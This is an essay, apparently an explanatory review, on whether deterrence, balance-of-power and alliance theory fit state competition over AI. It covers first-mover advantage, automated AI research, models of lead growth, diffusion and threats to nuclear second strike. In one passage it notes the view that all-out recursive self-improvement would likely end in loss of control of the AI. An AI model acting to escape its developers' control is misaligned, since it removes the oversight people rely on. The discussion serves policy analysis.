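# Do Deterrence, Balance of Power and Alliances Apply to Competition over AI?

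## What are deterrence, balance of power and alliances, and what would it mean for them to apply to AI?

Deterrence, the balance of power and alliances are concepts from international relations that strategists use to explain why powerful states threaten one another, hold back from war and join forces. The balance of power is by far the oldest of the three, and Little (2007) says it has been central to the field for the past five hundred years. Deterrence theory developed alongside nuclear weapons. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, traces the modern literature to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*.

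Governments and companies now compete over artificial intelligence, and writers on that competition have borrowed much of the older vocabulary of deterrence, balance of power and alliances. It is an open question whether they should, because each concept works only under certain conditions, and states competing over AI may not meet some of the conditions that nuclear-armed states met during the Cold War.

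Deterrence, balance of power and alliances all belong to grand strategy, which is how a state matches all its means (military, economic, diplomatic) to its long-term security aims. *Beyond the buzzword* (Silove, 2018) found that scholars broadly agree on the features of grand strategy, but some use the term for a plan, some for a set of principles and some for a pattern of behaviour. Winston Churchill, quoted in Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2024), claimed that for four hundred years England had sided with the weaker powers of Europe against the strongest one. He also called this an "unconscious tradition", so by his account England had a grand strategy in the sense of a pattern of behaviour, though nobody had planned it.

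### Denial, punishment and compellence

To deter someone is to persuade them not to act by convincing them that the act is unlikely to succeed or would do them too much harm. A state can threaten to make the act fail, which is called deterrence by denial, or to inflict harm that outweighs whatever the act gains, which is called deterrence by punishment. NATO used both during the Cold War, planning to stop a Soviet advance into Western Europe and to retaliate for one. Because it had fewer ground forces than the Warsaw Pact, both threats relied heavily on American nuclear weapons, as Biddle notes.

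A threat of denial is easier for an attacker to judge than a threat of punishment, because it can count the tanks in its path but has to guess whether the defender would retaliate when doing so could widen the war for both sides. For this reason, some of the classic theorists reviewed in *What Deters and Why*, a RAND study for the US Army (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), thought denial more persuasive. Denial is also hard to distinguish from ordinary defence.

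Schelling's 1966 chapter *The Art of Commitment* distinguishes deterrence from compellence, his term for a threat meant to make someone do something. A state that deters sets up its threat and waits, leaving the first move to the other side. To compel, a state has to move first, set a deadline and keep up the pressure until the other side gives way. The garrison in West Berlin was a deterrent, and it was clear what it was there to resist. If the same troops had pushed into East Berlin to make Soviet forces withdraw, there would have been no obvious place to stop.

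Compellence is harder than deterrence. Biddle cites Alexander Downes's review of five empirical studies, which put compellence's success rate at about 35 percent. Schelling also points out that a demand to stop something already under way shares some features of compellence, even when people call it deterrence. Any threat meant to halt a rival's AI development involves such a demand, because the rival has already started.

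### What a deterrent threat needs

Schelling derived the conditions for an effective threat from the logic of bargaining. Mazarr and colleagues took factors from the literature and checked them against 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to protect another country, studying four of the cases in depth. Their factors overlap a good deal with Schelling's conditions.

For deterrence to work, the target has to know what it must not do. The deterring state therefore has to set a red line, an act that it says will trigger its response, and both sides have to be able to see when someone crosses it. Mazarr and colleagues could not identify a case in which deterrence failed when the United States had been entirely clear about its interests and intent.

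The deterring state also needs the capability to carry out its threat, and the target has to believe that it is willing to do so. Schelling illustrates the difference with a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who walks around London with explosives in his pocket and his hand on the trigger. The police leave him alone because they believe he would press it. Most governments cannot convince others that they are fanatics, so they have to build credibility in other ways. They station troops where they would have no choice but to fight, or give up options that an opponent might expect them to take in an emergency.

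Deterrence also depends on how the target itself weighs the likely losses and gains from acting against those of its other options. Soviet leaders played down the risks of invading Afghanistan in 1979 because they were preoccupied with the danger of losing a client state, and staying out looked worse to them. Mazarr and colleagues conclude that motivation is the first variable to examine and sometimes the decisive one, since a weakly motivated aggressor is easy to deter, while one whose fear verges on paranoia can be impossible to deter. This looks like the hardest condition to meet for AI, because a government that expects a rival's AI to leave it defenceless may accept a great deal of punishment to avoid falling behind.

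All of this assumes that the target weighs costs. Schelling argues that a threat is useless against someone who cannot hear it, understand it or control himself. Governments can also fail to weigh costs, as Japan did when it went to war in 1941 despite strong evidence that the war would ruin it.

Finally, a deterrent threat has to come with a believable assurance, a condition that gets less attention than the others. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person believes that stopping will keep him safe. If he expects to be shot anyway, the threat gives him a reason to shoot first. Schelling thought that Western governments forgot the need for assurance because it was usually implicit in their own threats.

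The evidence for these conditions is weaker than their familiarity suggests. A state that does not attack may never have intended to, and Mazarr and colleagues concede that researchers often cannot tell, even afterwards. Their cases concern large conventional attacks on third countries that the United States sought to protect, so they apply to AI only by analogy. The scholars they review also disagree on basic points. Richard Ned Lebow concluded that leaders who start crises mostly act out of fear and that threats often cannot influence them. Paul Huth found that most such leaders sought strategic gains, and that the defender's military and diplomatic moves did affect the outcome. In Huth's cases, defenders who responded in kind, firm but willing to bargain, succeeded nearly 80 percent of the time. The conditions can help analysts identify where a particular threat is likely to fail, but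 not estimate its chance of success.

### The balance of power

People make three different claims with the phrase "balance of power", and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

"Balance of power" can describe how power is distributed among states. Some writers use the phrase only for a fairly even distribution, in which no state can dominate the rest. The balance is already hard to describe because power has no single measure. One index that Defense Priorities mentions, from the Correlates of War project, combines military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. A country's stock of AI chips would hardly affect this index, except through the electricity the chips use.

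The balance of power can also be a prediction that states will act to keep any one of them from dominating. Theorists call this balancing. A state can balance internally, by building up its own power, or externally, by allying with others. The reasoning is that no government stands above states to protect them, so each has to fear whichever grows strongest. Habsburg Spain, Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany each provoked a coalition that eventually defeated it. In the Cold War, by contrast, there were only two great powers and no third state's allegiance could tip the balance, so what the United States and the Soviet Union built at home mattered more than which allies they recruited.

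Finally, the balance of power can be a policy, the advice that states should balance or preserve an existing balance. American strategists disagree about whether the United States should follow it. Primacists want the country to keep an unchallengeable lead and think such a lead is stable. Restrainers expect that lead to provoke coalitions that would undo it, and would leave more of the balancing to regional powers. Defense Priorities is a think tank that favors restraint, so a history in which every would-be hegemon is ruined suits its argument. Most of the think tank's examples also come from one continent.

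### Alliances, the security dilemma and two related ideas

In an alliance, states combine their power against a shared threat, usually by promising to defend one another. Members need not like each other, as when capitalist and communist states fought together against Nazi Germany, but they do need to believe the promise. Schelling remarks that no one doubts federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American troops would defend France. Because of such doubts, deterring an attack on someone else, which theorists call extended deterrence, is generally harder than deterring an attack on oneself.

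In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Land-based nuclear missiles, for example, are vulnerable to other missiles, so a cautious state builds spares to be sure that some survive an attack. Its rival sees a larger force aimed at it and builds more as well, even if neither state wants a war.

Rivals that expect the balance of power to shift may respond with a preventive attack or with arms control. A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, not to forestall an attack already under way. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a much-criticised example. Such attacks often result from a commitment problem, which is a state's inability to promise credibly that it will not exploit power it gains later. Arms control is the more hopeful response. Rivals agree to limit their weapons, as the United States and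 the Soviet Union did with nuclear missiles, and look for ways to check that the other side complies.

### Who competes over AI, and for what

In *The AI Balance of Power* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Segal calls the AI world bipolar, with the United States and China dominant. He reports that the United States had forty notable models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three. In May 2025 the United States held about 75 percent of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips, and China 15 percent. Because these figures are old, they are better evidence of the countries' ranking than of their exact shares. They don't show how much such a lead is worth or how long it might last.

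Besides models, states compete for compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, and for the energy that data centres consume. They also compete for researchers, though this contest is less one-sided. The United States attracts the most talented researchers, but China trains close to half of the world's top tier. States also compete over diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, a government and its armed forces. A country that trails in building models can still lead in using them. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope for something like this. Each wants an advantage in some part of the supply chain to depend less on Washington and Beijing, but Segal is unsure whether this hope is realistic.

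The military part of the competition is harder to define because AI is not itself a weapon. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) sorts AI's present and near-term military uses into intelligence analysis, decision support, integration into weapons such as drones, and cyber operations. A state that wanted to deter "military AI" would have to decide which of these uses to deter.

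The older theories are also harder to apply to AI because of the role of companies. The theories assume that states hold the power and do the balancing, but private firms such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do most of the leading American work on AI. Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. Firms and the government sometimes clash, as when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. American forces were using the company's Claude model in operations in Iran at the time. Segal argues that the Communist Party is plainly in command in China, though the interests of firms and the state sometimes diverge there too.

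### Three assumptions about the technology

Much of the disagreement about deterrence and AI comes from different assumptions about the technology. It helps to choose one assumption before asking what follows for strategy. Three assumptions cover most of what people have in mind.

Suppose AI is an important but ordinary general-purpose technology. Lonergan, following Michael Horowitz, compares it to electricity, which is not a weapon but improved almost everything armies do. Such a technology could still have large effects. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the possible effects of AI to those of the Industrial Revolution, which unfolded over decades and changed the sources of national power, as coal and steel became newly important. On this assumption, states gain and lose ground gradually, rivals have time to respond, and there may be no single event worth deterring.

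Suppose that several states reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary, at about the same time. Each would become much more capable, but the balance of power among them might not change much. The obvious precedent is the Cold War after both superpowers had a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Most deterrence theorists believe that this made both of them cautious. It is unclear whether AGI would give states anything comparable, since a state could have excellent AI and still be unable to protect its data centres. Even a six-month gap between states would matter a lot if progress were accelerating, though it would matter little if progress were steady.

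The third possibility is that one state is the first to reach superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Segal reports that many leaders of the frontier labs think it could arrive within three to five years, and that other researchers are more sceptical. The lab leaders know the technology best but also have the most to gain from the forecast. Automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little or no human work, is the step that would make a lead decisive. If systems can improve themselves quickly, the gap between the leader and everyone else could widen until nobody can close it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have this scenario in mind when they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

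These assumptions could each hold at different times. AI might behave like electricity for some years and then stop doing so. Under all of them, companies build the systems, so "a state reaches AGI" is shorthand for a firm on its territory reaching AGI and the government getting to use it, though the government may not get that access automatically.

Governments' beliefs about AI may matter as much as the facts, because deterrence depends on how the target perceives a threat. If Washington thought superintelligence was close and Beijing thought AI was a general-purpose technology like electricity, each would misread the other's threats. A data centre that one side considered ordinary infrastructure could look to the other like a bid for dominance.

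### Three senses of "apply"

The distinctions within the balance of power also apply to deterrence and alliances. Saying that one of these concepts applies to AI may mean that it describes what states are doing now, predicts what they will do, or is good advice about what they should do. These claims need different evidence, and any one of them can be true without the others.

A description requires a record of behaviour. Segal's figures support the description "bipolar" reasonably well, but they do not show that anyone is balancing. A prediction requires a mechanism and some reason to think it will operate in a new setting. Early deterrence theory did poorly by this standard. Robert Jervis, whom Mazarr and colleagues quote, complained that its first claims became conventional wisdom with little evidence behind them, and serious testing came decades later. Advice requires a prediction and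 a judgement about what is worth risking if the prediction fails.

Lonergan suggests that the prospects for deterrence depend on whether a state is trying to stop a rival from developing a future superintelligence or from using AI in particular military ways. She sees serious obstacles to deterring development. Nobody can say precisely what the forbidden capability would look like, or which signs would show that a rival was about to reach it, and if everyone expects it to bring an enormous advantage, no available threat may be large enough. She allows that a state might still influence a rival by credibly threatening the power supplies, data centres and chips that the work depends on. Deterring specific uses in specific situations seems more feasible to her. That would reverse the usual pattern, in which a standing, general deterrent is easier to maintain than one against a particular act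 in a crisis. She offers these as propositions for others to test, and her essay mostly concerns AI as it already exists.

The concepts are easiest to misuse as advice. If states balanced as reliably as the theory predicts, nobody would need to urge them to. A plan for deterrence can be sound advice even if no state has adopted it, provided that the states concerned could draw a visible line, make a threat the target believes, and assure the target that restraint will keep it safe.

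## How large and lasting an advantage could a lead in AI give a state?

Threatening a rival's AI programme, or forming an alliance against that rival, makes sense only if a lead in AI is very valuable. A state's first-mover advantage is the benefit it gains by reaching an AI capability before its rivals. If this advantage is small, or fades within a year or two, most of the drastic policies strategists have proposed would do more harm than they could prevent.

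The largest advantage anyone has in mind is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other things big enough to allow "complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*). Opinions differ widely on how plausible this is. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) divides people who work on AI and national security into three camps. Sprinters expect AGI to arrive soon and be profoundly disruptive. Marathoners think AI will spread selectively, one sector at a time, and sceptics are reminded of the dot-com bubble. Webster thinks the United States should go all-out for AGI if the sprinters are right, and do almost the opposite if the sceptics are.

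### From faster research to a decisive lead

The argument that a lead in AI could be decisive starts with the automation of AI research. AI companies employ people to design experiments, write code and look for better ways to train models. If AI systems could do all of that work, the supply of good researchers would no longer limit the speed of progress. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical firm that builds an AI able to do world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a person, then runs 10,000 copies of it. Together, the copies would do roughly the work of a million researchers. The paper argues that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year, and it does not claim that progress would be a million times faster.

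Assuming that a million extra researchers would speed up research only tenfold is cautious. Some caution is reasonable because researchers need chips to run their experiments, and adding more researchers does not make a long training run finish sooner.

A modest lead in AI could become a large gap in capability even if the follower makes no mistakes. Suppose one state is six months ahead. At a steady pace, its lead is worth six months of progress. If it automates its research first and goes ten times faster, it will have made five years of progress, at the old pace, by the time its rival automates too. The rival may then speed up just as much and stay six months behind, but each of those months now contains ten months of progress at the old pace.

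The leading state could use its advantage to develop weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals in most contests while nuclear deterrence stayed in place. It might, for example, have far better drones or a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's critical infrastructure all at once. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces, leaving them at its mercy. Because superintelligence would speed up all later military research, they compare a state that alone possessed it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They also think that a recursion, their term for fully automated AI research, could put a state ahead for years or indefinitely even if progress never became explosive.

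A state with a lead in AI might be able to win by sheer quantity of weapons, without needing a new kind. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that robots would eventually automate physical labour as well as cognitive work. Economic growth could then reach tens of percent a year, he argued, and within a decade at most the leading economy would be far larger than its rivals. It could build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

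Forethought considers a case in which a country outgrows the rest of the world without attacking anyone or breaking any international norms. One of its arguments relies on superexponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. If two economies follow the same path one year apart and grow at a constant 3 percent a year, the leader is always 3 percent larger. If growth accelerates to 10 percent a year and then to 50, the same one-year lead makes the leader 10 percent larger and then 50 percent larger. Forethought leaves aside whether other countries would intervene militarily as the gap opened, which is a major limitation for strategic purposes.

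Each step in this case could fail separately. Automated research might speed up progress less than expected, the leader's methods might leak, or five years of progress in AI might not produce five years of progress in weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that all-out recursive self-improvement would likely end in loss of control of the AI, so by their account the state that pursued it fastest would probably not benefit from its lead.

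### What more intelligence does not fix

The political scientist James Fearon thinks people make the case for a decisive lead too easily when they assume AGI can do anything. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he compares this to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI could do whatever the laws of physics permit, no defence against it would be possible, and in his view the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because no safeguards would be strong enough to trust even one's own government with such powers. Fearon suggests asking instead what a superintelligence could not do, or would struggle to do.

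Physics and randomness both limit the advantage a state could gain from AI. An AGI will not travel faster than light, for instance. And if a general chooses a line of attack by flipping coins in private, no adversary, however intelligent, can know the choice before the order goes out.

Missing information limits prediction more generally. Whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028 depends on an enormous number of interactions that nobody can observe, and the number grows the further ahead one looks. An AGI might forecast better than people, but its owner would have trouble confirming that it did. A surprise attack on a major power happens once, under conditions nobody can rehearse, so the owner would have no track record to check the forecast against. Fearon applies this argument mainly to nuclear forces, which he does not expect AGI to overcome.

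For ordinary military power, the most important limit is the need to coordinate people and factories. If an AGI worked out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well, people would still have to build the factories and organise production, and the armed forces would have to change how they train and operate. This takes thousands of decisions by people who want different things and don't tell each other everything they know. Some of these difficulties are mathematical. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual preferences into a collective choice can satisfy a short list of modest requirements, so an AGI cannot discover one.

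Construction is also slow. The RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses building times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. If those times don't shrink, a state with a six-month lead in software would wait years for much of the hardware it needs to exploit that lead.

Some of these limits are more reassuring than others. Randomness and missing information prevent a state from being certain that it will win, but states have dominated others without that certainty, as Spain did in the Americas. The need for people and factories is more of an obstacle because it slows the leader down and gives rivals time to respond. It is also the limit that automation is most likely to weaken, since robots that build factories would leave fewer people to coordinate. Fearon accepts that early users of AGI might gain on the battlefield, as Azerbaijan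 did when drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, but he considers that nothing very new in the history of military technology.

He suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient. Doing so would depend more on the quality of the country's government and society than on its AGI.

### Ding's argument from diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made a similar argument about whole economies. The standard explanation is that a country rises by dominating innovation in a leading sector (a fast-growing new industry built around a major breakthrough) and collecting monopoly profits from it. Ding proposed in his doctoral thesis (2021) that the spread of general-purpose technologies does more to change which country leads, and he developed the idea in his book *Technology and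 the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

Ding starts from the idea that a technology makes no difference until people use it, a point he repeats in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*. A new industry, however profitable, is a small part of an economy, while nearly every sector can adopt a general-purpose technology such as electricity. If one country adopts it more widely than its rivals, modest gains in many sectors add up to a lead in productivity. Adoption depends on factors such as how many engineers a country trains and how well its universities and firms share knowledge. The country that is best at these is not always the one that made the breakthrough. Meacci (2025), who reviewed the book for *International Affairs*, takes its central claim to be that spreading technology across industries matters more than leading in any one of them.

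Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain became the most productive economy by putting new machinery to work across many trades. In the second, Germany was strong in the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain, which Ding credits to the spread of machine tools and standardised production through American manufacturing. During the third, American policymakers in the 1980s feared that Japan would become the leading economy through its dominance in consumer electronics and semiconductors (Wellisz, 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). Japan never took the lead, which Ding attributes to the United States being better at spreading computers through the rest of its economy.

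Three cases are a small sample, and a general-purpose technology is easier to recognise a century later than at the time. The theory is also narrower than people sometimes assume. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, Ding said that the book is about how technology gave Britain economic leadership, if technology did drive its rise, and does not claim to explain why Britain became a great power. A country can lead in productivity without being able to defeat its rivals, and we can learn little from a slow shift in productivity about what would happen if a new weapon appeared suddenly.

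AI may also differ from the technologies that Ding studied. Electricity spread slowly partly because factories needed new layouts and workers needed new skills. AGI might do some of the redesign and training itself. Adoption has already become faster in some cases, such as smartphones, which went from 10 to 50 percent adoption in about four years, according to figures Sytsma uses. And a company that uses AI to improve AI doesn't need the rest of the economy to adopt anything. Ding's history is therefore a poor guide to the first step of the argument for a decisive lead, but a much better guide to how long a state would take to become richer or better armed.

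Some policy analysts still find it more useful to think about the competition in terms of diffusion. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that national security officials are preparing for a sprint to AGI when they should be preparing for a marathon to spread AI. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races between the United States and China, including those to innovate, to get AI into national security organisations and to get it into the economy.

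### When a lead grows and when it fades

The two sides disagree about whether the forces that widen a lead are stronger than those that narrow it. Sytsma models this question economically, with two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware.

In one part of the model, wider deployment generates data that improve the technology, at a rate β, and better technology leads to wider deployment, at a rate ρ. Working against this, the leader's technology leaks to the follower at a rate *a*, and its lead in deployment fades as the market fills up, at a rate *b*. When hardware is plentiful, a small lead grows by itself if

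βρ > *ab*.

In one of Sytsma's illustrations, both leads fade fairly fast (*a* and *b* are 0.2) but the feedback is very strong (β and ρ are 0.9). The gap widens because the product of the feedback rates, 0.81, is much larger than the product of the fade rates, 0.04. In another illustration, AI progress stalls. The feedback rates are 0.05 and 0.1, the leads fade at a rate of 0.25, and the follower catches up because 0.005 is smaller than 0.0625. So a lead could last even if AI never improves itself, as long as the leader learns enough from its extra users or keeps spending its extra income on hardware that its rival can't afford.

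Automated AI research adds a more direct loop, in which a technological lead makes itself larger. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different values for these rates and head starts of 3 to 24 months. Only 20 to 24 percent of the runs converged, whatever the length of the head start. When capital adjusted quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years in 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 percent of runs with a two-year one. About 96 percent of all the runs with a hundredfold gap included this loop. In the runs that diverged by less than a hundredfold, the leader ended up only about 30 percent richer on average.

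Sytsma presents these results as a study of mechanisms, not a forecast, and the percentages should not be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew the rate at which a technological lead grows or fades evenly from a range of −0.3 to 0.5, so the lead was self-reinforcing from the start in about five of every eight runs, and most runs could be expected to diverge. Longer head starts don't make divergence more common, largely because the model's equations are linear and the size of the initial gap therefore cannot affect whether it grows. Sytsma also assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and that nobody loses control of it.

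The model is more useful for showing what analysts would need to measure, especially how fast a leader's methods leak. It also suggests that the right time to respond depends on why the lead is growing. Sytsma simulated a follower that waits until the leader's income is five times its own, then uses a package of measures to slow the leader's research and hardware expansion. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the runs where the lead came from deployment or hardware, but in only 6 percent of those where the technological lead reinforced itself.

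### What current evidence shows

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "lead" 26 percent of its AI research, up from under 1 percent in February. The company produced this figure itself and used its own models to rate the work. Still, such a steep rise within six months is what one would expect early on if the case for a decisive lead were right.

If the 26 percent of research that Claude leads at Anthropic took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, a project would still need 74 percent of its former time, a speed-up of about 1.35. To reach the tenfold speed-up in *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI would have to eliminate 90 percent of the time that research takes. The real speed-up at Anthropic could be higher than 1.35, since Claude presumably also helps with research that people lead, or lower, since the work it leads takes time and needs checking.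 Even full automation might not reach tenfold. Sytsma cites an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that full automation would make progress in AI software three to six times faster, and software accounts for only around half of the improvement in frontier models.

How quickly rivals copy the leader is harder to establish. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece, puts the American lead over China in frontier models at two to three months, down from more than a year, despite strict export controls on chips. It doesn't explain where the figure comes from, so it is best treated as one informed opinion. The figure is consistent with what some American companies are asking for. Anthropic supports tighter export controls and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. It hopes these policies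 will give democracies "a commanding lead by 2028". Anthropic would benefit commercially from them, but its support also suggests that it thinks its rivals could catch up.

Even an accurate estimate of the lag between released models could miss a lead in unreleased ones. Segal notes that most of the insight into the models' strengths and weaknesses is in the laboratories, so outsiders have to compare what companies release. A company that kept its best system for internal research could extend its lead without outsiders seeing it, and its rivals would have no outputs to copy. Today's lag may therefore be short partly because the leaders sell access to their best models.

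How much advantage a lead of a given number of months provides depends on how fast research is moving. Two countries with equally good models could also differ in how many copies they can run, so the large American lead in compute would matter a great deal if AI systems were used as a workforce. Comparing frontier models can also miss Chinese progress. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to compete in other ways.

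The evidence on how well China spreads technology is mixed. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told a Senate committee that China was far from being a scientific and technological superpower, judged by its capacity to spread technology. According to The Cipher Brief, however, China is probably ahead in spreading AI. It cites more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, over 100 million daily users of ByteDance's Doubao chatbot, and China's 54 percent share of new industrial robots in 2024.

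These figures do not refute Ding. When a foreign firm downloads a Chinese model, the model may raise productivity in that firm's country but do little for China's. A chatbot can have many users without changing how they work. The robots are better evidence because Chinese industry is using them, but Ding's theory is about adoption across nearly all sectors, not only in factories. Three years is also long enough for China to have improved. Settling the question would require productivity data from many sectors over several years, and the competition may have changed by the time those data exist.

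Leading in AI also has drawbacks, which are easy to leave out of a comparison of models. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, examines how the United States or China might lose power as well as gain it, and does not assume that AGI would bring dominance. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026) suggests scoring the competition by net benefits, meaning what a country gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson draws on Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are normal in complex technological systems to argue that resilience could itself be a strategic advantage. A country that adopts AI first has less time to prepare for such accidents, while one that follows six months later can learn from them, provided that AI is not advancing so fast that six months is a long delay.

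## Does nuclear deterrence survive advanced AI?

Nuclear weapons limit what a state could do with a lead in AI. Even with a huge economy and excellent drones, it could not safely invade a country that can destroy its cities in return. In "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace examine whether AI could remove this limit. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they point out that the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times North Korea's economic power, yet can do little to coerce it on issues it cares about. They think that if AI undermined nuclear deterrence, one state could become able to dominate the others. They expect deterrence to survive, but are much less sure if AI progress is very fast.

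### Why a secure second strike deters

Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, follows Schelling in arguing that the destructive power of nuclear weapons matters less than a state's ability to use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A small country with a few weapons that would survive an attack can therefore deter a much larger one from invading, so Fearon thinks the balance of power lost its old meaning for nuclear states.

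He compares conflicts between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. A secure second strike makes invasion very unlikely, but the bidding can still end in nuclear war.

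To retaliate, a state needs some of its weapons to survive, someone able to launch them, and some warheads that reach their targets. Most nuclear powers rely on variety and redundancy. The United States has submarines, bombers and missiles in hardened silos. Russia and China also move missiles on trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

AI could take away a country's second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, in two ways. It could enable a disarming first strike, in which the attacker destroys the other side's weapons or cuts them off from their commanders before anyone can fire them. Or it could make missile defence so good that hardly any surviving weapons would get through.

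### The case that AI could end it

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways AI might erode mutual assured destruction. It might find every mobile launcher, enable a missile defence that eliminates a rival's ability to strike back, or produce a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide. They say little about how AI would do these things. They rely more on the expectation that faster military research would also produce weapons nobody has thought of yet. That expectation is hard to test or rule out.

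AI could make mobile missile launchers and submarines easier to find. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. AI could sift through them and greatly reduce the area an attacker would need to search, or bombard, to destroy a mobile launcher. Winter-Levy grants that this is in many ways a proven use of AI, but doubts that it would make a disarming strike possible. To find submarines, AI might combine faint traces from many kinds of sensors, even if each trace means little on its own.

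In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that to escape nuclear retaliation, an attacker has to prevent the defender from launching on warning (firing back before the first warheads land), destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept whatever survives. It also has to overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that the military requirements have been too expensive to meet rather than physically impossible, and thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware tenfold for whichever country leads.

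The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is a bad investment. Pimpale imagines the price of an interceptor falling to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, which would make defence the better investment.

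That example needs a hundredfold fall in cost, though. The tenfold fall he predicts would only make the interceptor cost as much as the missile, before counting decoys. Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious on his own evidence, which includes the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Production makes up 31 to 51 percent of their spending. If AI made all their research and administration free but left production costs unchanged, their total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects savings in production as well, because it includes a lot of engineers' time and the price of many components mostly reflects the cost of developing them. He may be right, but for a tenfold fall, AI would have to make nearly everything the manufacturer pays for cheaper. His argument also assumes a large and lasting lead, since a rival only a few months behind would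 soon be building cheaper missiles too.

### Why it is hard to find every weapon

RAND researcher Edward Geist's *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023) makes the most detailed case against a disarming strike. Herbert Lin (2025), reviewing the book for the Arms Control Association, considers its main insight to be that more sensor data will not solve the attacker's problem.

One reason is that the data may be wrong, because a sensor can be faulty or an enemy can plant a false report. An analyst therefore needs a theory of which reports to ignore, and can't get that theory from more data, which may be wrong for the same reasons.

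Geist's other reason comes from computer science and would apply even if the sensors worked well. Sensor fusion means combining reports from many sensors into one picture of where everything is. Many different pictures usually fit the same reports. A hundred possible sightings, each either real or false, give more than 10³⁰ combinations. New data rule out some pictures, but they also add constraints that every remaining picture has to satisfy. In the hardest cases, the computation required grows faster than anyone could add computers. An attacker has only minutes or hours to carry out a disarming strike, so a calculation that would take a billion years is no use.

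This does not prove that nuclear forces are safe. Lin notes that the result concerns the worst case and that many real situations may be much easier. Programmers also often handle intractable problems by accepting a nearly optimal solution. Both points seem weaker for a first strike than for an ordinary battle, because a state that hides its weapons is trying to create hard cases, and a single submarine missed by an approximate solution could destroy several of the attacker's cities. Still, Winter-Levy says he might not go as far as Geist, and it seems safer to treat intractability as one serious obstacle among several.

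Decoys make the attacker's problem worse by adding targets that look real. Deception can be as simple as building dummy launchers, or hanging netting over roads so that satellites cannot tell which vehicles have moved. AI could improve it by faking images or steering underwater drones that imitate a submarine. Geist calls a system that does this a "fog-of-war machine". Hendrycks and colleagues list the same machine among their possible superweapons, but the state that is hiding its forces seems likely to gain more from it. As Lin points out, the defender knows its own systems best and can test its countermeasures against a simulated attack, while the attacker has to plan without knowing them.

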